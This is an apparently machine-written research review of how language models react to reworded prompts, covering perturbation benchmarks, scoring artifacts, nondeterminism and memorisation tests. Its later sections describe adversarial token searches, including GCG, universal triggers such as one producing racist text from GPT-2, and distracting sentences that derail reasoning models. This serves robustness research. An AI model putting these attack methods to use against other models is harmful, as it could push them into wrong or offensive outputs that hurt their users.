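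Safeguards make the extraction test harder to apply. Gemini continued *Harry Potter* on request, but GPT-4.1 stopped after a chapter even with its safeguards bypassed. If courts test the chatbot as the company offers it, adding a filter could change whether the model "contains" a copy, even though the weights would stay the same. Testing the weights alone requires access that outsiders rarely have.

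How often users receive the text is irrelevant under both views, but it matters for fair use because courts consider harm to the market for the original. OpenAI compares the 4.4% that the publishers' experts recovered per article with the 16% that experts extracted from a book in an earlier case over Google's book search, which Google won. A court could accept that fair use argument and still find that the model contains copies.

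## Tests that reword a prompt without changing its meaning

Most research on prompt changes that preserve meaning uses ordinary test questions instead of memorised passages. The reported effects range from almost nothing to most of a model's accuracy. Much of that range comes from how researchers score answers and whether they allow for random variation.

### Early studies of formatting and paraphrase

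Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the characters that separate fields. The largest gap they found between two equivalent formats was 76 percentage points of accuracy, according to Sadrieh's *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) studied paraphrased instructions, using 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test examples. The paraphrases changed the models' scores and their ranking.

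Larger models were not necessarily more stable. Sadrieh cites work by Cao and colleagues (2024) on Llama 2 chat models, in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 15.6 at 70 billion. The larger model's scores on its best and worst prompts differed by 45 points. Gaps like 76 and 45 points are the largest found in a search through many prompts, so they don't show how much a typical rewording changes scores.

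### What Brittlebench changed

*Brittlebench*, which Romanou and colleagues at Meta revised in October 2026, covers more kinds of change and more recent models. Its main results come from applying 15 perturbations, in four groups, to six sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Group | Changes to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted common words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words |
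| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o |

The check that found only five damaged questions in 2,400 covered the four word-level changes most likely to alter meaning. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and the AI judge agreed with them 94% of the time. Annotators separately rated about 98% of the paraphrases four or five out of five. These checks show that the questions were still answerable, but one full of typos may be harder to read.

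The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the eight models lost. Each group's figure is the loss from its worst variant. The last column averages the losses from all 15 variants.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average of the four groups | Average of all 15 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
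| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

Taking the worst variant makes a large difference to the measured loss. Runs of extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points, but spaces around punctuation lowered it by only 0.2. Padding with spaces or line breaks slightly raised its score, while padding with quotation marks lowered it. Llama 3.1 8B's 21.6-point loss from padding also came from quotation marks, since the other two kinds each lowered its score by less than 4 points.

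The worst-case score matters to someone who needs a guarantee, but it overstates the drop most users would see. It is also partly due to chance. Even if rewording had no effect and scores varied only at random, the lowest of six reworded versions would score below the original about six times in seven.

The losses also varied between question sets. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six sets, the 95% interval was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude's word-level loss and 0.7 to 12.4 points for GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing.

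A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Many of these changes were small. Swapping two neighbours in a list of six reduces the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94, and the average correlation after adding spaces around punctuation was 0.91. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks lowered the average further, to 0.67 and 0.63 respectively.

The largest drop came in a programming test, where word-level changes reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model copied the damaged words into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", for example, so the programs would not run, though the intended logic was often still there. A space inside a name changes the meaning of code, so this result is weak evidence about changes that preserve meaning.

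### Separating difficult questions from sensitive ones

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the results into two parts, one for the difficulty of the questions and one for the effect of wording. They score each answer as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

total variance = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance within each question

This invented example has four questions and four wordings.

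| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Paraphrase | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

Accuracy is 50% under every wording, so comparing scores would show no sensitivity to wording. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.156 is the variance between the questions' averages and 0.094 is the average variance within a question. Wording therefore accounts for 37.5% of the total.

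In *Brittlebench*, this share was about half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. It was over half on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The share of variance that falls within questions can be high even when wording rarely matters. If a model answered 98% of questions correctly and its few errors were scattered at random across questions and wordings, the variance would be small, but nearly all of it would fall within questions. Romanou and colleagues also point out that harsher perturbations would raise the share, so it depends on which changes the researchers choose.

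### The objection that rigid scoring creates the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring method. Some tests ignore the model's written reply and count the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Others search the reply for an answer in a fixed format. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would give the correct answer in another form.

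Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and compared ways of scoring the answers. These included comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options, and having an AI judge decide whether each reply matched the correct answer. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

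Automatic scoring doesn't always cause this problem. On mathematics questions, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes improving probability scoring by giving each answer option the score of its most probable paraphrase.

The improvement was smaller on the harder questions in GPQA, where the judge raised the correlation for the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators also marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each of six sets, under all 12 templates. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA, so the choice of template affected whether Gemma 2 was right on nearly half the GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability, but the figures also fit the example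 above, where accuracy stays level while individual answers change.

*Brittlebench* had models write out a reply and used a program to extract the letter inside an answer tag, instead of using option probabilities. This method can still penalise a model for the format of its reply. When the prompt included worked examples and padding with quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell to 10.7%. Random guessing would score roughly 20–25%, so many of its replies probably contained no answer the program could extract.

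A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 gives a rough idea of how much scoring matters for a stronger model. It left out questions where the program could not extract an answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces then reduced accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 5.1 points in the main results. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the separate analysis gives more weight to larger question sets. They suggest that failed extraction may explain part of the measured loss, but not all of it.

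AI judges are also language models responding to a prompt, so they too can be sensitive to its wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that rewording a judge's instructions reduces its agreement with its own earlier verdicts by more than random variation would. Hua and colleagues got similar results from a second judge and from human annotators, so this sensitivity probably does not explain their findings.

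### Variation between identical prompts

Even greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt, partly because computers round the result of each calculation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition depends on how many requests the hardware processes together. The small difference in the total can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher.

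*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs from greedy decoding varied with the type and number of processors. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the variation in token probabilities.

The effect on overall scores is usually small. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), the scores of three recent models varied by 0.2 to 1.6 points over five runs. Individual answers vary more, because many changes cancel out in the average. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that two greedy runs of the same prompt gave one correct answer and one incorrect answer in 0.2–4.9% of cases.

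To measure the effect of wording alone, researchers need to run every wording several times. For one question with K runs of each wording, the estimate is

effect of wording = variance between the wordings' average scores − (run-to-run variance ÷ K)

Suppose a model answers question 2 in the table correctly on 75% of runs, whatever the wording. The run-to-run variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. With one run per wording, all of this variance looks like an effect of wording. With 20 runs per wording, the averages for each wording still have a variance of about 0.009, and subtracting 0.1875 ÷ 20 leaves an estimated wording effect close to zero.

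A simpler method compares how often answers disagree with and without rewording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* applied it to Qwen 3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Two sampled answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, and answers to two different wordings differed 17.2% of the time. Nearly two-fifths of the disagreement would have occurred without any rewording. The effect of wording still exceeded random variation in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

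Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a prompt only once, so they could not make this correction. Random variation of a point or so can't explain Llama 3.1 8B's loss of 21.6 points, but it could explain Claude's loss of 0.4 points from paraphrasing. The variance shares are less secure, because random changes to individual answers cancel out in an accuracy score but add up in the variance.

GPT-5 lost between 3.6 and 5.7 points from ten of the 12 changes that did not involve padding, including mild ones such as spaces around punctuation, but almost nothing from padding. Because the losses were so similar across unrelated changes, they might reflect some other difference between the runs. Repeating the baseline would have tested that.

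Averaging over runs also makes smaller effects detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of comparing two models on the same 164 programming problems. The difference has to be about 8 points to be statistically significant with one run each, but only 2–4 points when runs are averaged.

Random variation can also hide the effect of rewording. *JudgeSense* compares a judge's consistency across paraphrases with its consistency across identical prompts. One judge contradicted itself on more than a fifth of identical prompts, which left little room for paraphrasing to make it less consistent.

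Studies of one particular change to a prompt need a further control. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the change's effect with that of a neutral paraphrase that alters a similar share of the tokens. The paraphrase shows how much the output changes after any edit of that size.

### Newer models and extended reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight such models on law school admission questions. One prompt just asked for the answer, another assigned the model an expert persona and a method, and a third required a single letter.

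| Model | Simple request | Persona and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

None of the eight models showed a significant difference between prompts on the full set of 1,037 questions. Ku could also rule out differences of more than two points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The last model in the table had seemed highly sensitive in a smaller test of 77 questions, with scores from 53% to 70%, but this sensitivity disappeared in the larger test. The strongest models' scores were so close to 100% that they had little room to vary. Ku also changed only the instructions, not the questions, so the result doesn't show how reasoning models handle typos.

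Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step. Reasoning raised its accuracy, but word-level changes still lowered that accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning. They tested GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, so those results may not apply when it reasons for longer.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested some of the latest models on 136 groups of four closely related prompts, many of them about images. They ran each prompt six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four prompts in a group correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

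GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts and got all 16 attempts right in 92.4% of the groups. The same two figures were 93.4% and 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, and 95.6% and 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from prompts that it got right on only some runs.

More reasoning helped much more on some tasks than on others. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of groups with 16 correct answers from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. An AI judge scored the replies, and an audit flagged only 3% of those marked wrong as possibly correct, so rigid scoring is unlikely to explain the failures.

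However, this is only indirect evidence about wording, because the variants rename objects, reorder clauses or alter images, and some change the correct answer. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which suggests that it was simply harder. Kelly and colleagues also chose prompts that earlier models had failed, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary questions.

### Medical questions

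A patient and a doctor may describe the same condition in different words. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) tested this by swapping professional and everyday terms in health questions. The open models' accuracy fell by 1.8 points on average, and GPT-4.1 Nano's did not fall. Adding false information to the prompt lowered accuracy much more, by 6.8 and 8.0 points, but that changes the content of the question as well as its wording.

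Individual answers can be much less stable than these averages suggest. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images, and found that paraphrasing the same set of questions changed 3.3% of one model's answers and 36.8% of another's.

The evidence in Alkaeed's *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) is weaker because the study used 100 questions and older models such as GPT-3.5, and mostly measured how similar the replies were to reference answers. GPT-3.5's rate of valid replies fell from 99% to 96% when the method replaced medical terms, and to 94% when it restructured sentences. At least one replacement was wrong. The method turned "auscultation" (listening to the body's internal sounds) into "stethoscope", so some of the measured effect may come from prompts whose meaning had changed.

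*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) compares clinical and general models on reworded prompts. It leaves frontier models and reasoning modes for future work, and the newest models with extended reasoning may behave differently on medical questions.

### Training models to be less sensitive

Sadrieh tested four models and found that one prompt template was rarely the best or worst across all examples. On average, 54% of the variability in results for individual examples came from the interaction between the template and the example. A wording's effect on one question is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, which makes it hard for developers to recommend one wording for every question.

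One way to handle this sensitivity is to ask the same question in several ways and combine the answers, but this multiplies the computation required and leaves the model itself unchanged. Developers can also fine-tune a model on many phrasings of each instruction. Some methods penalise differences in the model's output probabilities between phrasings, while others push its internal representations of equivalent prompts closer together.

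Sadrieh found that training on several phrasings at once can produce conflicting updates. Each phrasing has its own gradient, which determines whether training should raise or lower each of the model's weights. For 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings required opposite changes. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so these conflicts cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

Sadrieh's two methods adapt other researchers' techniques for merging separately trained models. For each weight, they find the direction in which the gradients from most phrasings point and average only the gradients that point that way. One method first discards the smallest values, while the other discards values at random and scales up the rest to compensate.

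When training updated all of a model's weights, these methods nearly halved the variance for individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Training on more phrasings alone raised accuracy the most but did not reliably reduce this variance. The methods that penalised differences between phrasings or aligned their representations also failed to reduce it reliably, because their gains on the training tasks did not carry over to the test tasks.

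## Searches for token substitutions that produce a chosen output

A researcher can reword a prompt and measure the effect, or choose the effect first, such as a wrong answer or a particular next word, and have a program try token substitutions until one produces it.

The effect of a substitution can be systematic in three ways. It is reliable if the output changes nearly every time, targeted if the output is one the researcher chose in advance, and general if the same tokens also work on prompts or models that the search did not use.

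### How gradients guide a search

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so testing every replacement at a single position would take more than 50,000 runs of the model. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced a shortcut that later searches build on. It uses the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does, such as the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. One backward calculation through the network gives the gradient of the loss for each number in a token's embedding. The same kind of first-order approximation that Liu and Chu applied to hidden states then estimates the effect of any swap:

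change in loss ≈ gradient · (new token's embedding − old token's embedding)

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, the gradient was (2, −1) and the old token's embedding was (0.5, 0.5). Switching to a token at (1.0, 0.2) should raise the loss by 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.3) = 1.3, while switching to one at (0.1, 0.9) should lower it by 1.2. A single gradient therefore gives an estimate of the change in loss for every token in the vocabulary.

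Replacing a token is a large change, so the estimates are rough, and later versions of the search test the best candidates directly:

1. Run the model on the text and calculate the gradient at the position to change.
2. Estimate the effect of every possible replacement and make a shortlist of the best.
3. Run the model with each shortlisted token and measure the actual loss.
4. Keep the winner, or the original token if no candidate beats it, and repeat at another position.

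Ebrahimi and colleagues used their method to change individual characters in news stories that a program sorted into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one story switched the label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. The search made the program mislabel more than nine out of ten stories with at least 90% confidence. People's accuracy in labelling the stories was only about 2 percentage points lower on the altered versions than on the originals.

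Swapping whole words while preserving the meaning was much harder. With strict rules about which words could replace each other, the search fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. The character changes were reliable, but each story needed its own search, and the search did not target a particular wrong topic.

### Guided and random substitutions compared

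A guided search is informative only if it has a larger effect than random substitution at the same rate. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 300 Wikipedia passages, using four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The search replaced up to 5% or 30% of the tokens, at randomly chosen positions, to maximise the loss. The control put a random token at each position the search had changed.

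The table gives the range of averages across the six models. Output divergence is the edit distance between the continuations of the original and altered passages, divided by the length of the longer continuation.

| Measure | Tokens replaced | Random | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output divergence | 5% | 0.18 | 0.24–0.26 |
| Output divergence | 30% | 0.57–0.58 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Loss per token | 5% | 3.92–4.81 | 4.48–5.38 |
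| Loss per token | 30% | 8.29–8.87 | 9.80–11.03 |

Guided substitutions did more damage than random ones in every model at both rates. The difference in the continuations was modest, especially at 30%, where random tokens already changed most of the text. The difference in loss was larger but is harder to interpret, because the loss appears to include the altered passage. Part of the increase would then come from the model failing to predict the strange tokens that the search inserted.

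The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of the gradient, because the search tried 50 candidates at each position and the control tried one. When Chan and colleagues limited the search to the single best candidate by gradient, GPT-2's loss at the 30% rate was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it was 11.65. Much of the advantage may come from testing many tokens and keeping the most damaging one. A control that tested 50 random tokens per position would show how much the gradient adds.

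The damage was consistently greater on average, but Chan and colleagues were not searching for substitutions that produce a particular output. They also ran the search separately on each model, so the results don't show whether substitutions found on one model would work on another.

### Reaching a chosen next token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested whether a search could find a prompt that makes a language model produce a chosen next token. They placed up to ten tokens found by the search before a Wikipedia excerpt of 8–32 tokens and checked whether greedy decoding then produced the target. For prompts of four or more tokens, they used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens.

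| Target token | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| The actual next token in the Wikipedia text | At least 97% in all three models |
| One of the model's 75 most probable next tokens | At least 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% in Falcon 7B |

The actual next token is an easy target because a model often ranks it near the top already. The evenly drawn targets are a harder test, and the search still reached nearly half of them. Among those it reached, a token's original rank had little relation to how many tokens the search had to add. Some of the lowest-ranked tokens became the most probable after the search added four or fewer tokens, so a large logit gap doesn't guarantee protection against a search.

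These figures are lower bounds, since a better search might reach more targets. The additions were also large relative to the text, and each target was only one token of output. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to future work.

They also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. A target output is out of reach if the original text pushes the layer's output too far in directions unrelated to the target. The added tokens can correct a distance at most proportional to their number. This result covers the numbers inside one layer, not how the whole model chooses a token, so it doesn't explain why the search missed more than half of the evenly drawn targets.

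Later work, however, found that current models were seldom controllable on simple tasks (*GenCtrl*, 2026). In an example from *Controllable AI* (2026), researchers tried to adjust the formality of Gemma 3 4B's writing by giving it feedback over five turns. Barely half of the possible range of formality could be reached from at least 90% of starting conversations. These findings are compatible with those of Bhargava and colleagues, who could use any string of tokens, chose a new one for each text and needed to control only one word.

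### Triggers that work on many prompts

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for strings that produce a chosen output when added to any input. Their method starts with a string such as "the the the" and replaces its tokens to lower the average loss for the chosen output across a batch of inputs. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%.

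In a task where models judged whether one sentence followed from another, adding the word "nobody" to the second sentence reduced three models' accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less on pairs where it did follow. The search had used only two of these models. "Nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, and all three models had apparently learned to rely on that association, which explains why the trigger worked so generally.

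Wallace and colleagues also targeted specific answers in a reading test. They put a trigger containing the chosen answer at the start of each paragraph and counted how often a model gave exactly that answer. They searched for triggers using one model or two separately trained copies of it, then tested the triggers on three other models.

| Chosen answer | Copies used in search | Original model | New model 1 | New model 2 | New model 3 |
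|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "january 2014" | One | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| "january 2014" | Two | 39.4% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 18.4% |
| "new york" | One | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| "new york" | Two | 42.9% | 14.4% | 30.7% | 8.4% |

The triggers were targeted and partly general, but they failed on more than half of the questions even in the original model. Removing some words from a "new york" trigger raised its success on the second new model to 51.3%, which suggests the search had fitted some of those words to quirks of the original model. The surrounding words mattered more than the particular answer, since replacing "new york" with "los angeles", without a new search, gave a success rate of 49.2% in the original model.

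The researchers could target only a type of content with GPT-2. They found a six-token trigger on the smallest version that produced explicitly racist text in 63% of its samples and in 58% of samples from a larger version.

Most of the models in these tests predate today's chatbots. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple checks can detect ungrammatical triggers like these, and looks for more natural ones.

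### Transfer between language models

Later studies also found that unreadable prompts can work on models other than the one used in the search. *RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts for tasks such as changing the sentiment of a sentence. One of the best was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Its prompts transferred between models, including from smaller to larger ones, but how well they worked depended on both the model used in the search and the model that received the prompt.

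*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) searched for strings that had the same effect as an ordinary prompt. The researchers found 100 such strings using Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, and tried them on other models. GPT-4 rated whether each response answered the ordinary prompt. More than half of the strings earned the top rating on every model except Claude 3 Haiku. But each search began from a prompt supplied by GPT-4, so meaningful words that survived the search may partly explain why the strings worked on other models.

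Even readable prompts don't reliably transfer between models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested written guidance optimised for one model on other models solving the same puzzles. Performance rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

### Irrelevant additions and reasoning models

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched without using gradients for irrelevant sentences that make models get mathematics problems wrong. According to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, GPT-4o wrote candidate sentences, DeepSeek V3 attempted the problems with these sentences added, and another model judged the answers. The researchers then tried the most effective sentences on stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1.

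Adding "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports that the triggers together increased errors by more than 300%, which would mean at least four times as many, but elsewhere it describes errors as "more than 300% likely", which could mean three times as many. The effect on accuracy also depends on the starting error rate. Tripling an error rate of 2% leaves 94% of answers correct, while tripling one of 20% leaves 40% correct.

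The sentences are more general than most tokens found by search, since they work on different problems and on models that the search did not use. They are untargeted, because any wrong answer counts as a success.

Misleading content can have a larger effect than irrelevant content. *Semantic Deception* (2025) tested models on simple additions whose wording contained increasingly strong misleading cues. DeepSeek R1 was half as likely to answer correctly at the fourth level of cue strength as at the first, partly because it sometimes responded to the apparent meaning of the words instead of doing the sum. DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length before answering, did better than R1. Among OpenAI's models, however, the reasoning model o1 did much better than GPT-4o.

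### Tokens that were rare in training

Some tokens disrupt a model on their own, so no search for a harmful combination is needed. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found them while developing a method for finding prompts that produce a chosen completion. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it replied "distribute". A GPT-3 model responded to similar requests with evasions, insults and unrelated words, and sometimes gave different replies at temperature zero. They tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and found 374 that the models had trouble repeating, of which they classed about 133 as truly strange. The others were mostly fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics".

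The usual cause is that developers often build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that was common in the first may then be almost absent from the second, so the model has little chance to learn what the token means.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found a way to detect under-trained tokens from a model's weights. In many models, the embedding of a token that rarely appears in training stays close to zero. In others, the token's output weights resemble those of tokens known to be unused. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to output the token if it were normal. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. When they tested nearly the whole vocabulary of one OLMo model, they found 191 such tokens, 175 of which were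 in the most suspicious 2%.

Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers built its vocabulary from its training data, had only ten confirmed cases. OLMo used almost the same vocabulary with different training data and had 178. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not a confirmed case in GPT-2, although all three share a vocabulary.

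These tokens reliably cause failures across many prompts, and outsiders who have the model's weights can predict which tokens will do so. But outsiders can't choose what the model will output instead, and a token that disrupts one model may be harmless in another.

### Adversarial compression as a test of memorisation

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned the search for a chosen output into a test of memorisation. They define the adversarial compression ratio as

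ratio = tokens in the target text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

They count a training passage as memorised if the ratio is above one. If a four-token prompt produces a twelve-token quotation, they argue, the model's weights must supply the rest. The search for a short prompt works as follows:

1. Start with five random tokens and use GCG to replace them with tokens that make the target more probable.
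2. If greedy decoding produces the target, start again with one token fewer.
3. If it doesn't within a set number of steps (200 at first), start again with five more tokens and a limit 20% higher.

The test can detect text that a model no longer completes when given its opening. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on facts about fictional authors and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps of the forgetting training, the model completed none of the forgotten answers exactly, but the search could still compress many of them.

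They also ran controls on Pythia models. The search compressed none of 100 random strings and none of a set of news sentences published after training. In Pythia 1.4B, it compressed almost half of a set of famous quotations. The random strings are a weak control because almost none of them could have a shorter prompt, whatever the model had memorised. Each prompt has only one output under greedy decoding, and there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as nine-token prompts.

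The news sentences were a better control, but the search later succeeded on unseen text. Cooper and colleagues used a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals as their control, and found a 22-token prompt that produced it in Llama 2 13B, a ratio of 1.05. For the 17-token Gretzky quotation, they found a 14-token prompt, a ratio of 1.21.

This differs somewhat from the original test. The released code checks each target token with the correct earlier tokens in place, and stops as soon as every one ranks first, often by a tiny margin. In 11 of 16 runs, the resulting prompt failed to reproduce the target when the model generated the text itself. Cooper and colleagues instead required a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per token. A prompt that barely meets this standard would produce the whole Brunson remark in about 9% of samples, and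 might not produce it at all under greedy decoding.

The Brunson prompt also contained several words from the remark, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario", so the model did not have to supply them. Cooper and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, adding a penalty to the prompt's length for words it shares with the target. A penalty of one token would be enough to lower the remark's ratio to one. The Gretzky prompt would still pass because it shares no words with its target.

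A penalty would not fix a more basic problem with counting tokens, which is that a short prompt could in principle pick out a sentence the model has never seen. Twenty-two tokens chosen freely from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 can convey about 329 bits of information. If a model gives each token of an ordinary sentence an average probability of one in 16, a 23-token sentence needs only four bits per token, or 92 bits in total, which seven freely chosen tokens could carry. The main obstacle is finding such a prompt, so better search methods could raise the ratio for unseen text too.

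To estimate how often the method gives false positives, a tester would need to run the same search on many matched controls, because one successful control is not enough.

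## What happens when the opening of a memorised passage is altered

In most studies of memorised text, researchers take a prefix that makes a model recite a training passage, change part of the prefix, and check whether the model still produces the suffix. This test is simpler than an adversarial search, which tries many token substitutions and keeps the ones with the desired effect. Some researchers report that memorised text resists changes to the prefix better than other text, and others that it is far more fragile. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what they changed and how they scored the output.

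### Replacing one token at a time

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024). They used GPT-Neo 125M, a small open-weight model, and 13,450 passages from its training data, each split into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. They counted 442 passages as memorised because the model reproduced the whole suffix from the prefix under greedy decoding. They compared these with the 12,422 passages for which it got at most the first ten suffix tokens right.

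In one experiment, each token of a 50-token prefix was replaced in turn with a random token, and the model then generated 50 tokens. The score was the number of generated tokens that matched the original continuation before the first difference. In one memorised passage, replacing the word "email" lowered the score by 45, although the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix. Other memorised passages also had a few distinctive tokens, some of them early in the prefix, and replacing one of these ended the recitation.

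On average, however, memorised passages were harder to disrupt than the others. Stoehr and colleagues compared 50 passages from each group and found that the memorised ones lost fewer matching tokens when a token in the prefix was replaced. Tokens near the end of the prefix generally had the most influence.

The average loss can be small even when the worst case is large. If one of 50 possible replacements in a prefix shortens the recitation by 45 tokens and the other 49 have no effect, the average loss is 0.9 tokens. Changing a word at random will then usually leave the recitation intact, but someone who knows which word matters can stop it with a single change.

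The score also exaggerates some of the damage, because it ignores everything after the first difference. One memorised suffix, from a newsletter sign-up page of *The Nation*, began "three actions in your inbox every week". After a replacement in the prefix, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week" and then continued with the memorised text. This counts as an almost total failure, although the model recited nearly the whole suffix. In other cases the model did stop reciting the memorised text. After a change to the prefix of a sign-up notice from *Time*, it wrote a new description of the newsletter instead of the memorised terms and conditions.

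These examples are typical of the memorised set, which also includes trademark notices and web code. The results may differ for a novel, because its wording is less formulaic and it probably appears in fewer copies.

### Rare words and the memorisation head

Stoehr and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network most involved in reciting a passage. Transformers move information between positions using attention heads, each of which gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others. Several of their analyses identified one head in an early layer. This head attended most to rare tokens, and its attention had a correlation of −0.97 with how common a token was in the passages. In the passage with "email", it attended strongly to that word. They suggest that the model may use the rare words in a prefix as a signature for looking up the passage.

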